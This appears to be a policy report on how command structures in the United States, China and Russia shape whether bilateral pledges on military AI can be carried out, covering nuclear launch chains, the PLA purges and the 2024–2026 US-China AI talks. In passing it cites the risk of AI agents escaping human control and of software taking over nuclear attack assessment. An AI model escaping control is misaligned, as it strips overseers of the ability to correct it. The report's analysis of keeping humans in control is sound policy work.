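# How different systems of military command affect bilateral agreements on military AI

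## Who commands the armed forces in the United States, China and Russia

In a bilateral agreement on military AI, two governments promise each other what their armed forces will let artificial intelligence do. Few such agreements exist. In the best known, from 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. No official talks had followed by November 2026, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026). Two leaders can agree on such a statement in one meeting, but the staff officers, missile crews and software engineers who would have to carry it out work in two chains of command that have little in common. The American armed forces answer to an elected president and a civilian department, while China's answer to a commission of the Communist Party.

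The promise also covers the steps that lead up to a launch. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, told the New York Times that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will now shape everything that informs a leader's decision on whether to launch. Keeping a human in control therefore involves warning centres and planning staffs that most leaders seldom see.

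An agreement is *implementable* if each side can turn it into orders that its forces follow, in a way that lets the other side check compliance and respond to a breach. Whether a government can do this depends a good deal on its *civil-military relations*, the division of authority, knowledge and influence between political leaders and the armed forces. Knowledge matters as much as authority, because a president may have the right to forbid something without knowing that a program in a warning centre already does it. *Command authority*, a narrower idea, is the legal and practical power to give orders that armed forces must obey.

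Nuclear forces depend on nuclear command, control and communications (*NC3*), the people, procedures and equipment that warn of attack, support the decision on whether to use nuclear weapons and transmit the launch order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an estimate of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems in the American NC3 architecture, spread across the services and commands. Any country's NC3 has to provide both negative and positive control. *Negative control* prevents anyone from using nuclear weapons without authorisation, through measures such as locks, codes and separate storage. Measures such as spare command posts and crews on alert provide *positive control*, which ensures that the weapons will work when ordered. The two are in tension. Keeping warheads inside a mountain, for example, greatly strengthens negative control but somewhat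 weakens positive control.

A system with a *human in the loop* cannot act until a person authorises the action, as when a missile crew must turn its keys to launch. A system with a *human on the loop* acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. "Human control" could mean either arrangement.

### The United States

Only the president can order American forces to use nuclear weapons. This policy dates from 1948, when the National Security Council adopted NSC-30, a paper that left the decision to the president. The Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, restated the policy in 2024. In *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Knight-Boyle (2025) traces the power largely to policy tradition, with the president's role as commander in chief as its usual legal support. The Congressional Research Service treats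 the power as inherent in that constitutional role. If the second reading is right, limiting the power by statute is harder to justify.

Preparation for a US nuclear launch order starts years before any crisis. The president issues guidance on what nuclear weapons are for and what they should achieve if deterrence fails. The defence secretary turns this into more detailed guidance, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officer, turns that into planning instructions for commanders. Planners then choose targets and match weapons to them, while lawyers check each option against the law of armed conflict. The approved options go into a "black book" that a military aide keeps near the president. Strategic Command, the headquarters in Omaha responsible for nuclear forces, keeps revising them. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, told Knight-Boyle that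 if Russia dismantled missile silos under an arms control treaty, the planners would take those silos off the target list. The United States therefore already has a routine for adjusting its war plans to international agreements, at least where they concern objects that planners can see.

If an adversary fires missiles, infrared satellites detect the heat of the engines almost at once. Ground stations send the data to Strategic Command, to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command in Colorado. Teams there give their commanders an initial judgement of how likely it is that the attack is real. Ground radars can detect the missiles about ten minutes after launch. Because radar and infrared work on different physical principles, detection by both is stronger evidence than detection by either alone. Meanwhile, officers start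 a conference, which more senior officials join later. In an apparent massive surprise attack, the commander of Strategic Command or the officer in charge at the Pentagon centre would probably bring in the president immediately. In slower cases, the defence secretary or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would join first and ask for the president if they saw the need.

When the US president wants to discuss nuclear options, the officer in charge at the Pentagon opens a formal decision conference. The commander of Strategic Command would probably brief the president on the options, and the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would give their views if asked. The president can choose a prepared option from the "black book", ask planners for a new one if time allows, or wait. To give the order, he identifies himself with a code from a card known as the "biscuit".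 The command centre converts the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters and could send it within a minute.

Launch crews check the message against codes in their own safes. A submarine's missiles would be ready about 15 minutes after the order, and launching them takes four people. Land-based missiles could launch in two minutes. Five two-officer crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and two crews are enough to launch them, so three crews could refuse without preventing the launch. Nobody can recall the missiles after launch. Analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* points out that no rule requires a launch on warning, and that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that American forces could absorb a first attack and still respond.

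Many people help carry out a nuclear launch order, but only the senior officers at the command centre and the commander of Strategic Command would know enough about the situation to question it. Missile officers in an underground capsule learn nothing about why the president gave it. The senior officers must obey legal orders and refuse illegal ones. Robert Kehler, a retired general who once led Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that an officer who received an unexplained order should first ask for more information, and he thought it implausible that officers would simply comply with an illegal one. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

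None of the president's advisers can veto a nuclear launch. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch, not the chain of command. Officials have still tried to intervene. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, worried about Richard Nixon's state of mind and told officers to check with him or Henry Kissinger before acting on a launch order. In the last months of Donald Trump's first term, Milley asked officers in the nuclear command system to call him if an order came. Knight-Boyle notes that officers down the chain would have had no duty to follow either man's instruction. Milley also telephoned his Chinese counterpart to say that the United States was not planning an attack, although he could neither order nor forbid a nuclear launch.

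Congress cannot overrule a launch order, and the president need not consult it, but it has slower ways to influence nuclear policy. The Pentagon must by law send Congress an unclassified description of any new nuclear employment guidance, and congressional committees can hold hearings, as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee did on launch authority in 2017. Members have also introduced bills, most of them about first use. Two bills, both titled the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025, would limit the president's freedom to strike first. Another would require the defence secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order when no war has been declared. The bills' sponsors generally accept that a president under nuclear attack would have no time to consult anyone.

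### Russia

On paper Russia has a similar arrangement, with an elected president as supreme commander-in-chief and a civilian defence minister below him. It differs in its General Staff, the central planning and command body of the armed forces, which has existed in some form since the eighteenth century. *The Central Brain of the Russian Armed Forces* (Waller and Gorenburg, 2024) compares the General Staff's work to the combined work of the American defence secretary's office and the Joint Staff, plus some of the tasks of the regional commands. The chief of the General Staff holds command authority over all the armed forces alongside the minister and the president. He is also first deputy defence minister, which puts him under the minister, although the president appoints him directly.

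Regional headquarters run Russia's conventional forces under the General Staff's supervision, but the General Staff commands the strategic nuclear forces directly. The General Staff's Main Operations Directorate turns political leaders' decisions into directives and combat orders and sends them to the troops, according to its head, Sergei Rudskoi. It shares this work with the National Defense Management Center, a command post in Moscow that the defence ministry set up in 2014 and that coordinates operations in real time. One of the centre's three main components controls the strategic nuclear forces. An order from the Kremlin to a missile unit therefore passes through only one uniformed organisation, the General Staff, which also wrote the plan.

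Russia's General Staff keeps out of open politics. As far as Waller and Gorenburg can tell, its chiefs have not pushed their own views on whether Russia should use force. They advise on what is feasible and how to do it, and leave the defence minister to judge whether a policy is wise. Ministers and chiefs fought over their unclear division of duties through the late 1990s and again in 2007 and 2008, until a reform in 2009 left planning and warfighting with the General Staff. A Russian president who promised limits on military AI would need the General Staff to write the rules, and would largely depend on it to learn whether units obeyed them.

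Russia's Perimeter system, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, also complicates any talk of human control. The Soviet Union designed it in the 1980s to pass on a retaliation order after an attack has destroyed the leadership. Moscow has published no full description, and most of the detail comes from retired Soviet officers. They say that the leadership switches the system on in a crisis, and that if sensors then register nuclear explosions and contact with the General Staff fails, authority passes to a small crew in a deep bunker, who can launch rockets that broadcast the order to the missile force. Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the strategic missile force, told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. How much of it now runs without people is not public. If the retired officers are right, a human remains in the loop at the last step, but that person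 is junior and acts on authority given in advance and information filtered by machines.

### China

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Communist Party, not to the government ministries. It is commanded by the Central Military Commission (CMC), a party body that Xi chairs. *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (Cunningham, 2019) is the fullest open account of how China would use nuclear weapons. It draws on Chinese officers' textbooks, military histories and newspapers. Cunningham found no public legal framework for the nuclear command system, so the outline below describes practice as those texts present it.

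The CMC and the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's seven-member top decision-making body, must both authorise any use of nuclear weapons and any rise in the alert level. A launch order probably goes from the CMC to its Joint Operations Command Center and then to the headquarters of the Rocket Force, the service that runs China's land-based missiles. From there it goes to one of six missile bases and then through brigade and battalion to the launch company. The regional theatre commands, which direct the army, navy and air force, can also direct some conventional missile units, but only the CMC can command nuclear ones. The CMC has controlled the missile force directly since 1967.

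The Rocket Force's automated command network lets its headquarters bypass intermediate levels and send an order straight to a brigade, a battalion or a single launch company, so that the loss of a base in an attack would not cut off the units below it. It also lets distant commanders watch launch preparations by live video. If every link failed, liaison officers could carry the order by hand. Chinese texts have described the system as "command automation" for decades, but in Cunningham's account the automation consists of sending commands, merging intelligence and monitoring launches. A pledge about automation in nuclear command would have to specify which of these functions it covered, since the PLA automated several of them long ago.

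Where strict control and survival have conflicted, Chinese leaders have put control first. In peacetime the PLA has kept most warheads away from the missiles, in a central depot tunnelled into a mountain in Shaanxi province. The warheads go to missile units only when the CMC and the Politburo raise the alert. At the lowest of the three alert levels, warheads and missiles stay apart; at the next, units prepare to carry out launch orders; at the highest, they stand ready to do so. China probably also has electronic or mechanical locks on its weapons, which would make separate storage partly redundant. Cunningham takes the leaders' attachment to separate storage as a sign of how much they value negative control. She found no evidence that they have delegated launch authority to anyone in case an attack kills them.

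This arrangement is hard to apply to submarines, because a crew at sea cannot collect warheads from Shaanxi or wait for a liaison officer. Cunningham warned that leaders might have to consider giving crews some authority in advance.

Some of her account is out of date. In 2019 she could not confirm that China had any early warning satellites, and she thought a working system was about a decade away. Defence24's *Launch on warning*, which draws on a July 2025 study by David Logan and Phillip Saunders, reports estimates of three to five such satellites and at least seven large radars. According to the Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military, as excerpted on Andrew Erickson's website (2025), China can detect an incoming intercontinental missile about 90 seconds after launch and alert a command centre at three to four minutes. American officials believe that China is working towards what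 its own writers call early warning counterstrike, which means launching its missiles before the enemy's arrive. California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military* quotes the judgement that China "probably made progress" towards this capability in 2024. With so few satellites, the loss of one could blind the network, and Chinese analysts want more sensors before they would trust a warning.

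Logan and Saunders find that the Rocket Force also now keeps part of the arsenal on continuous alert and trains its crews accordingly. In December 2024 it fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, which the Heritage Foundation, citing the Pentagon, describes as practice for this kind of launch. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) reports a Pentagon assessment that the PLA has probably loaded missiles into more than 100 silos.

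It is less clear that the warheads have moved. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates a stockpile of about 600. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counts about 34 of China's warheads as deployed and the rest as stored, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*. The United States and Russia each have roughly 1,800 deployed. If the figure of 34 and the Pentagon's silo count are both right, most of the loaded silos hold missiles without warheads. China would then have a small force that can fire within minutes and a much larger force that still follows the procedure Cunningham described.

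The Central Military Commission and the Politburo Standing Committee would have less time to authorise a strike by the part of China's nuclear force kept ready to launch on warning. Leaders who planned to absorb a nuclear strike before replying could take their time. An intercontinental missile flies for around half an hour, and a counterstrike on warning would have to fit detection, assessment, the agreement of both bodies and transmission of the order into that time. Leaders would be strongly tempted to let software do the assessment. Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences already attribute the same temptation to Washington, writing that AI could cut the American decision process from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. This is a forecast by worried outsiders and does not describe any known American procedure.

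The party has its own representatives throughout this chain. Senior commands have two leaders, an operational commander and a political commissar, usually of the same grade. The commissar's job is to keep the unit loyal to the party and its directives. Under the *chairman responsibility system*, the CMC chairman has the final say on all military matters. Xi's formal authority over the PLA is wider than an American president's over the US armed forces, because no legislature or court limits it. In practice, he can use only part of this authority, because he can attend to only so much himself and must rely on officers he trusts.

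### The purges of 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 Xi has removed most of the officers on the Central Military Commission (CMC). The CMC that took office in October 2022 had seven members, including Xi. Over three years he dismissed Vice Chairman He Weidong and two other members. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department. That left Xi and one general, Zhang Shengmin, a political commissar who made his career in military discipline.

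The CMC still had only two members, Xi and Zhang Shengmin, after the party's Central Committee promoted Zhang to the Politburo in late October 2026, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) and RTP's *China revê critérios de promoção militar para reforçar lealdade política*. The meeting confirmed the expulsion of 33 civilian and military officials but announced nobody to fill the empty seats, as ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026) reported. The party can next carry out a general renewal of its leading bodies at its congress in the second half of 2027.

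Many senior officers below the commission have also been purged or are missing. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) built a database of generals and lieutenant generals for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. In *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, they count 36 whom the party has officially purged since 2022 and 65 more who are missing or possibly purged. The second count is less certain because it is based on officers' absence from meetings they should have attended, and at least one theatre commander disappeared for a time and then reappeared. The political scientist Taylor Fravel calculates that the 101 cases affect about 52 percent of the PLA's 176 senior posts.

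Several of these men held posts through which a nuclear order would pass. Xi has purged all four past commanders of the Rocket Force, where investigators were pursuing corruption in procurement. The Joint Operations Command Center lost two leaders, and the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations, lost its chief and four deputies. By August 2026 newly promoted generals led key commands, but acting or unconfirmed officers still held many other senior posts, according to CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026).

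Specialists disagree about how much of this reaches the working levels. In CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, Joel Wuthnow of the National Defense University writes that the CMC no longer functions as an effective decision-making body. Lin and colleagues find that the bureaucracy below it still issues, passes down and carries out orders, and that daily operations have continued, but that complex tasks have suffered. In 2024 the PLA took three or four days to mount a large exercise after an act by Taiwan that Beijing disliked. In April 2025 it took 19 days and the exercise was hastily organised, though they add that political timing may explain some of the delay.

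Both judgements can be true, and together they matter for an agreement on AI. Passing a launch order down a prepared channel is a drill, but working out what "human control" requires of dozens of warning and planning systems, and then checking that units comply, is more like organising a complex exercise. It needs experienced staff with the standing to settle disputes. In the same collection, Thomas Christensen worries that if Xi removed generals partly because they voiced realistic doubts about meeting his goals, their successors have good reason to report only good news. If so, Xi could sincerely believe that his forces were keeping a promise when they were not.

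### The bargain between party and army

For decades scholars explained the PLA's place in Chinese politics with a model called *conditional compliance*. Ellis Joffe coined the term and James Mulvenon developed it. Under this model, the party and the army have a tacit bargain, dating back to Deng Xiaoping, in which the party gives the generals considerable autonomy in military affairs in return for their political loyalty. If the model holds, the details of a command network or a targeting program are left to the generals, and a party leader could make promises abroad about matters that the party has by long custom left to the army.

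Phillip Saunders, who directs a centre for the study of Chinese military affairs at the National Defense University in Washington, argues in *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges* that this bargain may be over. He points out that Xi claimed early on the right to make every military decision, under the chairman responsibility system, but used it with restraint for years. Promotions went to each part of the force in proportion and by age group, so generals who waited their turn got a chance at the top jobs. The purges of 2013 to 2015 removed many corrupt officers and allies of Xi's rivals but largely spared the most senior operational commanders. The current round has targeted so many of those commanders that lower-ranking generals have nobody left to protect them.

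Saunders suspects that scandals in the Rocket Force and in weapons development convinced Xi that running the PLA through trusted generals, and letting it police itself, was not working. He does not claim to know whether corruption, disloyalty, slow obedience or poor performance weighed most. Fravel thinks the depth of the purge suggests that dissatisfaction with performance was a major factor. In the official accusation against Zhang Youxia, which concerned authority, the army's newspaper charged that he and Liu had "seriously trampled on and undermined" Xi's position as chairman. If Xi mainly wanted better generals, he might restore some autonomy once he has them, but he will not if he objected to the autonomy itself.

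Saunders sets out four ways Xi might now control the army. He could appoint younger generals with fewer allies, rebuild the system of commissars and inspectors, keep officers off balance with regular transfers and purges, or bring in outside monitors such as the Ministry of State Security. Saunders doubts that any of these will solve the problem. The 2016 reforms already strengthened the inspectors, and the people they were meant to watch probably corrupted them. Constant purges would leave nobody in post long enough to learn the job. Outside monitors would break with the PLA's habit of guarding military information, which has long been a source of its bureaucratic power. Saunders expects Xi to appoint younger generals, modestly improve political supervision and spend more of his own time watching the army.

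Events since he wrote fit that forecast fairly well. AsiaOne's *China's Xi taps new military anti-graft chief, promotes 2 generals* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Xi appointed Zhang Shuguang, a veteran PLA discipline officer, to head the military's top anti-corruption body. After the October meeting, the CMC issued new rules for continuous assessment of officers' loyalty, and a commentary in the army's newspaper conceded that loyalty remains difficult to judge, with vague criteria and infrequent checks. The state news agency's description of the rules mentions no civilian monitors. The PLA is still mostly inspecting itself, so the purges have weakened the generals' side of the bargain without yet giving the party an independent view of what the army does.

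This leaves Xi with more power to make the PLA keep a promise than any Chinese leader in decades, but few reliable ways to find out whether it has. This situation may not last. Xi is 73, and Saunders expects that a successor would have less power in the party, know less about military matters and have fewer contacts among the generals, and might give the PLA back some autonomy to secure their support.

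The three chains compared as follows in late 2026; the Russian column rests mainly on Waller and Gorenburg's account from 2024.

| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who authorises** | The president alone | The CMC and the Politburo Standing Committee, both under Xi | The president as supreme commander-in-chief; the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff also hold command authority |
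| **Who transmits** | The National Military Command Center, with Strategic Command, to launch crews | The CMC's Joint Operations Command Center, then Rocket Force headquarters, bases and units; headquarters can skip levels | The General Staff, through the National Defense Management Center |
| **Who advises** | The defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the commander of Strategic Command, if the president asks | The generals on the CMC, only one since January 2026, with the Joint Staff Department for planning | The defence minister on policy; the chief of the General Staff on feasibility and options |
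| **Who oversees** | Congress, through laws, hearings and required reports, but with no veto over an order | Political commissars and party discipline inspectors, nearly all of them PLA officers | The president, who appoints the chief of the General Staff, and a civilian defence minister |

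## Who has negotiated on military AI, and whom they could bind

Most of the people who have negotiated on AI for the United States and China have been diplomats, White House staff and, since 2026, trade negotiators, who are outside the military chains of command that would have to carry out an agreement. The two presidents head both the negotiations and the armed forces, but few people below them have a role in both.

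### The PLA's two refusals

The Pentagon first tried to talk to the PLA directly. It twice asked to discuss AI risks while Gregory Allen was director of strategy and policy at its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and both times the PLA refused to allow the topic on the agenda. The requests were unclassified, but Washington had not publicly acknowledged them before Allen disclosed them in CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* in 2022. Allen worried that a Chinese warning system might falsely report an American surprise attack, leading China to start a war in the belief that it was counterattacking. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body, had recommended talks with the Chinese military on this kind of danger.

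In the same years, prominent Chinese figures called for such talks. Zhou Bo, a PLA senior colonel, wrote in the New York Times in 2020 that the two countries would need more rules on AI. Fu Ying, a vice chair of the foreign affairs committee in China's legislature, published similar appeals. At the United Nations, China supported a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons but not on developing them, while Chinese companies, some owned by the military, advertised such weapons for export. Allen concluded that China had little reason to agree to talks, because it earned credit abroad by calling for dialogue and the United States was already publishing its own rules on military AI without asking for anything in return.

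His account comes from one side and lacks the PLA's explanation. The refusals also fit the PLA's habit of guarding military information, which Saunders describes. It would help to know the reason, because Xi could overrule generals who refused on their own initiative, but if the party preferred public appeals to private talks, a better channel to the PLA would have changed nothing.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

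The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis from mid-2026, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security and the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology led the US side, and the foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs led the Chinese side. Neither government put a soldier in charge. China also did not choose the foreign ministry's arms control department, which suggests that it saw the talks mainly as part of managing relations with Washington.

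China and the United States held nuclear and military talks separately, and both depended on the wider relationship. China cut off nearly all talks between the two militaries for 17 months after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it ended the talks on reducing nuclear risks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*). A month later Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met Zhang Youxia, then a vice chairman of the CMC, in Beijing. According to Reuters, no senior American official is known to have met Zhang after that.

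On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published this one-sentence statement in its account of the meeting. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes the year of slow, difficult diplomacy that led to it. The leaders signed no agreement, set no date for further talks and named nobody to work out the details. Biden left office two months later, and the Geneva channel did not continue under the next administration.

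### The talks move to the trade negotiators

Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025. China raised AI as a possible area of cooperation, but the leaders did not discuss it in depth and, as of early May 2026, their officials had not followed up.

At the Beijing summit of 14 and 15 May 2026, the Chinese government announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result, but the US government issued no matching statement. According to Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement*, the fact sheet covered new boards for trade and investment, rare earths, Boeing aircraft, farm goods, Iran and North Korea. The two governments' accounts also differed on nuclear weapons. Trump told reporters that he had raised "denuclearization" and received "a very positive response", but the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, did not mention nuclear arms control in his press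 statement. Davenport adds that Chinese statements did not confirm what the White House reported about Iran and North Korea either.

The AI dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations, which Trump had assigned to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. His Chinese counterpart was He Lifeng, the vice premier responsible for finance and for trade with the United States. They chaired the first session in September 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. China's commerce ministry described the session as part of the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The ministry's announcement mentioned no military participants. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that he wanted the two sides to agree on the main risks, such as AI agents that escape control and hostile non-state groups. He did not mention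 nuclear command in these remarks, which the Hong Kong paper 信報財經新聞 carried in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

Xi visited Washington a few days later. The White House then announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with another session by November. It also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to the fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the leaders also agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry instead called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

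The foreign ministry also announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The governments therefore assigned AI and military crises to separate groups of officials, and neither government has published anything connecting the two.

It is not clear that Trump and Xi wanted the same thing from the dialogue. Trump had told the UN General Assembly that week that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI". The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026) contrasts this remark with Xi's call to keep AI under human control. Before the summit, Trump also wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to AFP's *US,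 China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

Bessent came closer to the subject of command in a speech on 10 November. He said he expected the dialogue to cover testing advanced models before release and ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). China's public summary listed neither topic.

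### What Trump, Bessent and the Chinese government reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, their third meeting that year. Bessent and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, sat beside Trump at the opening, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The meeting's best-known result comes from Bessent's CNBC interview the next day.

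In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent describes the agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be autonomous for major military actions. He later said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." The wording about "any military decisions" could cover a targeting program in a single brigade, but the wording about major operations would not.

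Trump was vaguer. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He did not mention the armed forces in either remark.

In the Chinese version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always stays under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view and does not mention military use of AI. It does report a joint decision to draw up an action plan for what it calls a constructive relationship of strategic stability, a phrase Chinese officials apply to trade and politics as much as to weapons.

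VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement on military AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Bessent's account is still some evidence of the agreement, since he was at the meeting and spoke on the record within a day, but it gives the armed forces very little to act on. Xinhua's report contains only a general wish and no new duty for PLA officers, and American officers have only a television interview with a cabinet member who has no authority over the military.

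Officials planned the next session of the AI dialogue for 27 November, again as part of the trade consultations. Wu Xinbo, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University, told the Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026) that working teams on both sides should now put the leaders' understandings into practice. Neither government has said who would be on those teams for military AI.

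### Why the counterparts do not match

An American diplomat who wants a promise about the PLA would naturally go to China's foreign ministry, but the ministry cannot instruct the PLA because it belongs to the state and the PLA to the party. Allen notes that this makes it hard for the ministry to speak for the PLA with authority. Asia Society adds that the ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the other bodies that matter for AI, including the planning commission and the internet regulator. The US State Department cannot command the Pentagon either, but the president's National Security Council staff is responsible for bringing the two departments to a common position before a negotiation. In China, the foreign ministry and the PLA share a superior only at the very top.

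China's defence ministry has a similar weakness, though it looks like a more promising partner. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, held several talks with his Chinese counterpart, Dong Jun, between September 2025 and January 2026. Hegseth is in the chain of command for most American operations, but Dong has no seat on the CMC and his ministry has no command authority over Chinese forces. For this reason, Reuters reports, American officials have long preferred to meet the vice chairmen of the CMC.

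That route narrowed in January 2026, when Xi purged Zhang Youxia. Drew Thompson, a former American defence official who had dealt with Zhang, asked in a Reuters interview whom Xi could now call together in a crisis, with only one general left on the CMC. The loss was limited because meetings with CMC generals had seldom achieved much. David Stilwell, a former US Air Force general and diplomat, said they were usually perfunctory, and the analyst Eric Hundman told Reuters that they tended to be scripted. Still, Zhang outranked the defence minister and could have taken an American question about warning systems to people who knew the answer.

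Bessent and He Lifeng are quite well matched as counterparts. Both are close to their leaders on economic questions and can deliver on tariffs. Both are handicapped on military AI because neither holds a position in a military chain of command. Bessent also has a small staff, and his department has little history in AI policy.

Asia Society calls the underlying problem an *expertise-authority gap*. In both countries, it argues, the people who know most about testing advanced AI models have little power to decide anything, while the people with power lack the specialised skill to judge the models. The American institutions illustrate this well:

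- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, knows the most about evaluating models. Leading companies let it test their systems voluntarily, but it cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing evaluations for a time.
- The National Security Agency has far more weight in Washington and strong technical staff. As an intelligence agency, it is an awkward choice for early talks with China.
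- The Energy Department's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested models from the company Anthropic in a top-secret setting since April 2024, to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon.
- The State Department's arms control bureau is responsible for strategic stability and escalation risk, yet it led neither the Geneva talks nor the dialogue that Bessent runs.

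A June 2026 executive order began to connect some of these bodies. It created classified tests of advanced models' cyber abilities and encouraged companies to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, though participation is voluntary.

In China, the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the planning commission and the security ministries each control part of AI policy, and none of them specialises in the risks of the most advanced models. The best-known Chinese safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes, some of which test models, though the network itself does not. The PLA follows AI separately through the CMC's Science and Technology Commission, which since 2018 has had teams in several cities looking for commercial breakthroughs the military could use. The PLA can therefore pass its own assessment of AI up to the CMC without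 going through any civilian ministry that talks to Americans.

Asia Society presents bureaucratic weakness as one constraint among several, and accepts that distrust and rivalry remain fundamental. Its analysis concerns general-purpose models built by private companies, so it fits military systems less well. For an AI tool inside a warning centre, the military largely has both the expertise and the authority. The Pentagon can test and restrict its own software, and American diplomats can cite its published policy on military AI. The PLA presumably has comparable power over its own systems, although outsiders know very little about how it tests them. The main difficulty in military AI is that the organisations with both the knowledge and the power to give orders are not the ones negotiating.

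### What civilian leaders in Beijing knew in 2007 and 2011

Observers have often cited two episodes from Hu Jintao's time as leader as evidence that the PLA withholds information from China's civilian officials. In one, on 11 January 2007, a Chinese missile destroyed an old Chinese weather satellite and scattered debris in orbit. The foreign ministry did not confirm the test until 23 January, days after the American government had disclosed it. Stephen Hadley, George W. Bush's national security adviser, wondered publicly how high up in the Chinese government people had known about the test and approved it.

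The other episode came exactly four years later, when China's J-20 stealth fighter made its first publicised flight on the day Hu received the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, in Beijing. When Gates asked about it, Hu and the civilians with him seemed surprised, according to American officials. Hu told him the flight had nothing to do with the visit.

The evidence that Hu did not know is thin in both cases. American observers had only a delayed statement and the expressions of people in a meeting. Hu chaired the CMC at the time, and would hardly have overlooked the years of funding and testing that a satellite-killing missile or a stealth fighter takes. He may have approved the programmes without knowing the test dates, or he may have found it useful to look surprised.

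The evidence is stronger that the foreign ministry did not know, or at least had no instructions, because it stayed silent for twelve days after the 2007 test and probably would not have done so if it had prepared. That alone would cause trouble for an agreement on AI. If the PLA tested an automated system that broke a pledge, the Chinese diplomats who had negotiated the pledge might learn about the test from the Americans. Xi has a tighter grip on the PLA than Hu had, so the two episodes may understate how much a Chinese leader knows today. They are a better guide to what the foreign ministry knows, because its formal position has not changed.

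### Approval at home and the form of the promise

In his 1988 article *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a *two-level game*. Negotiators bargain with each other, and each also bargains at home with those whose consent the deal needs. Putnam called the set of all deals that would win this consent a country's *win-set*. An agreement is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

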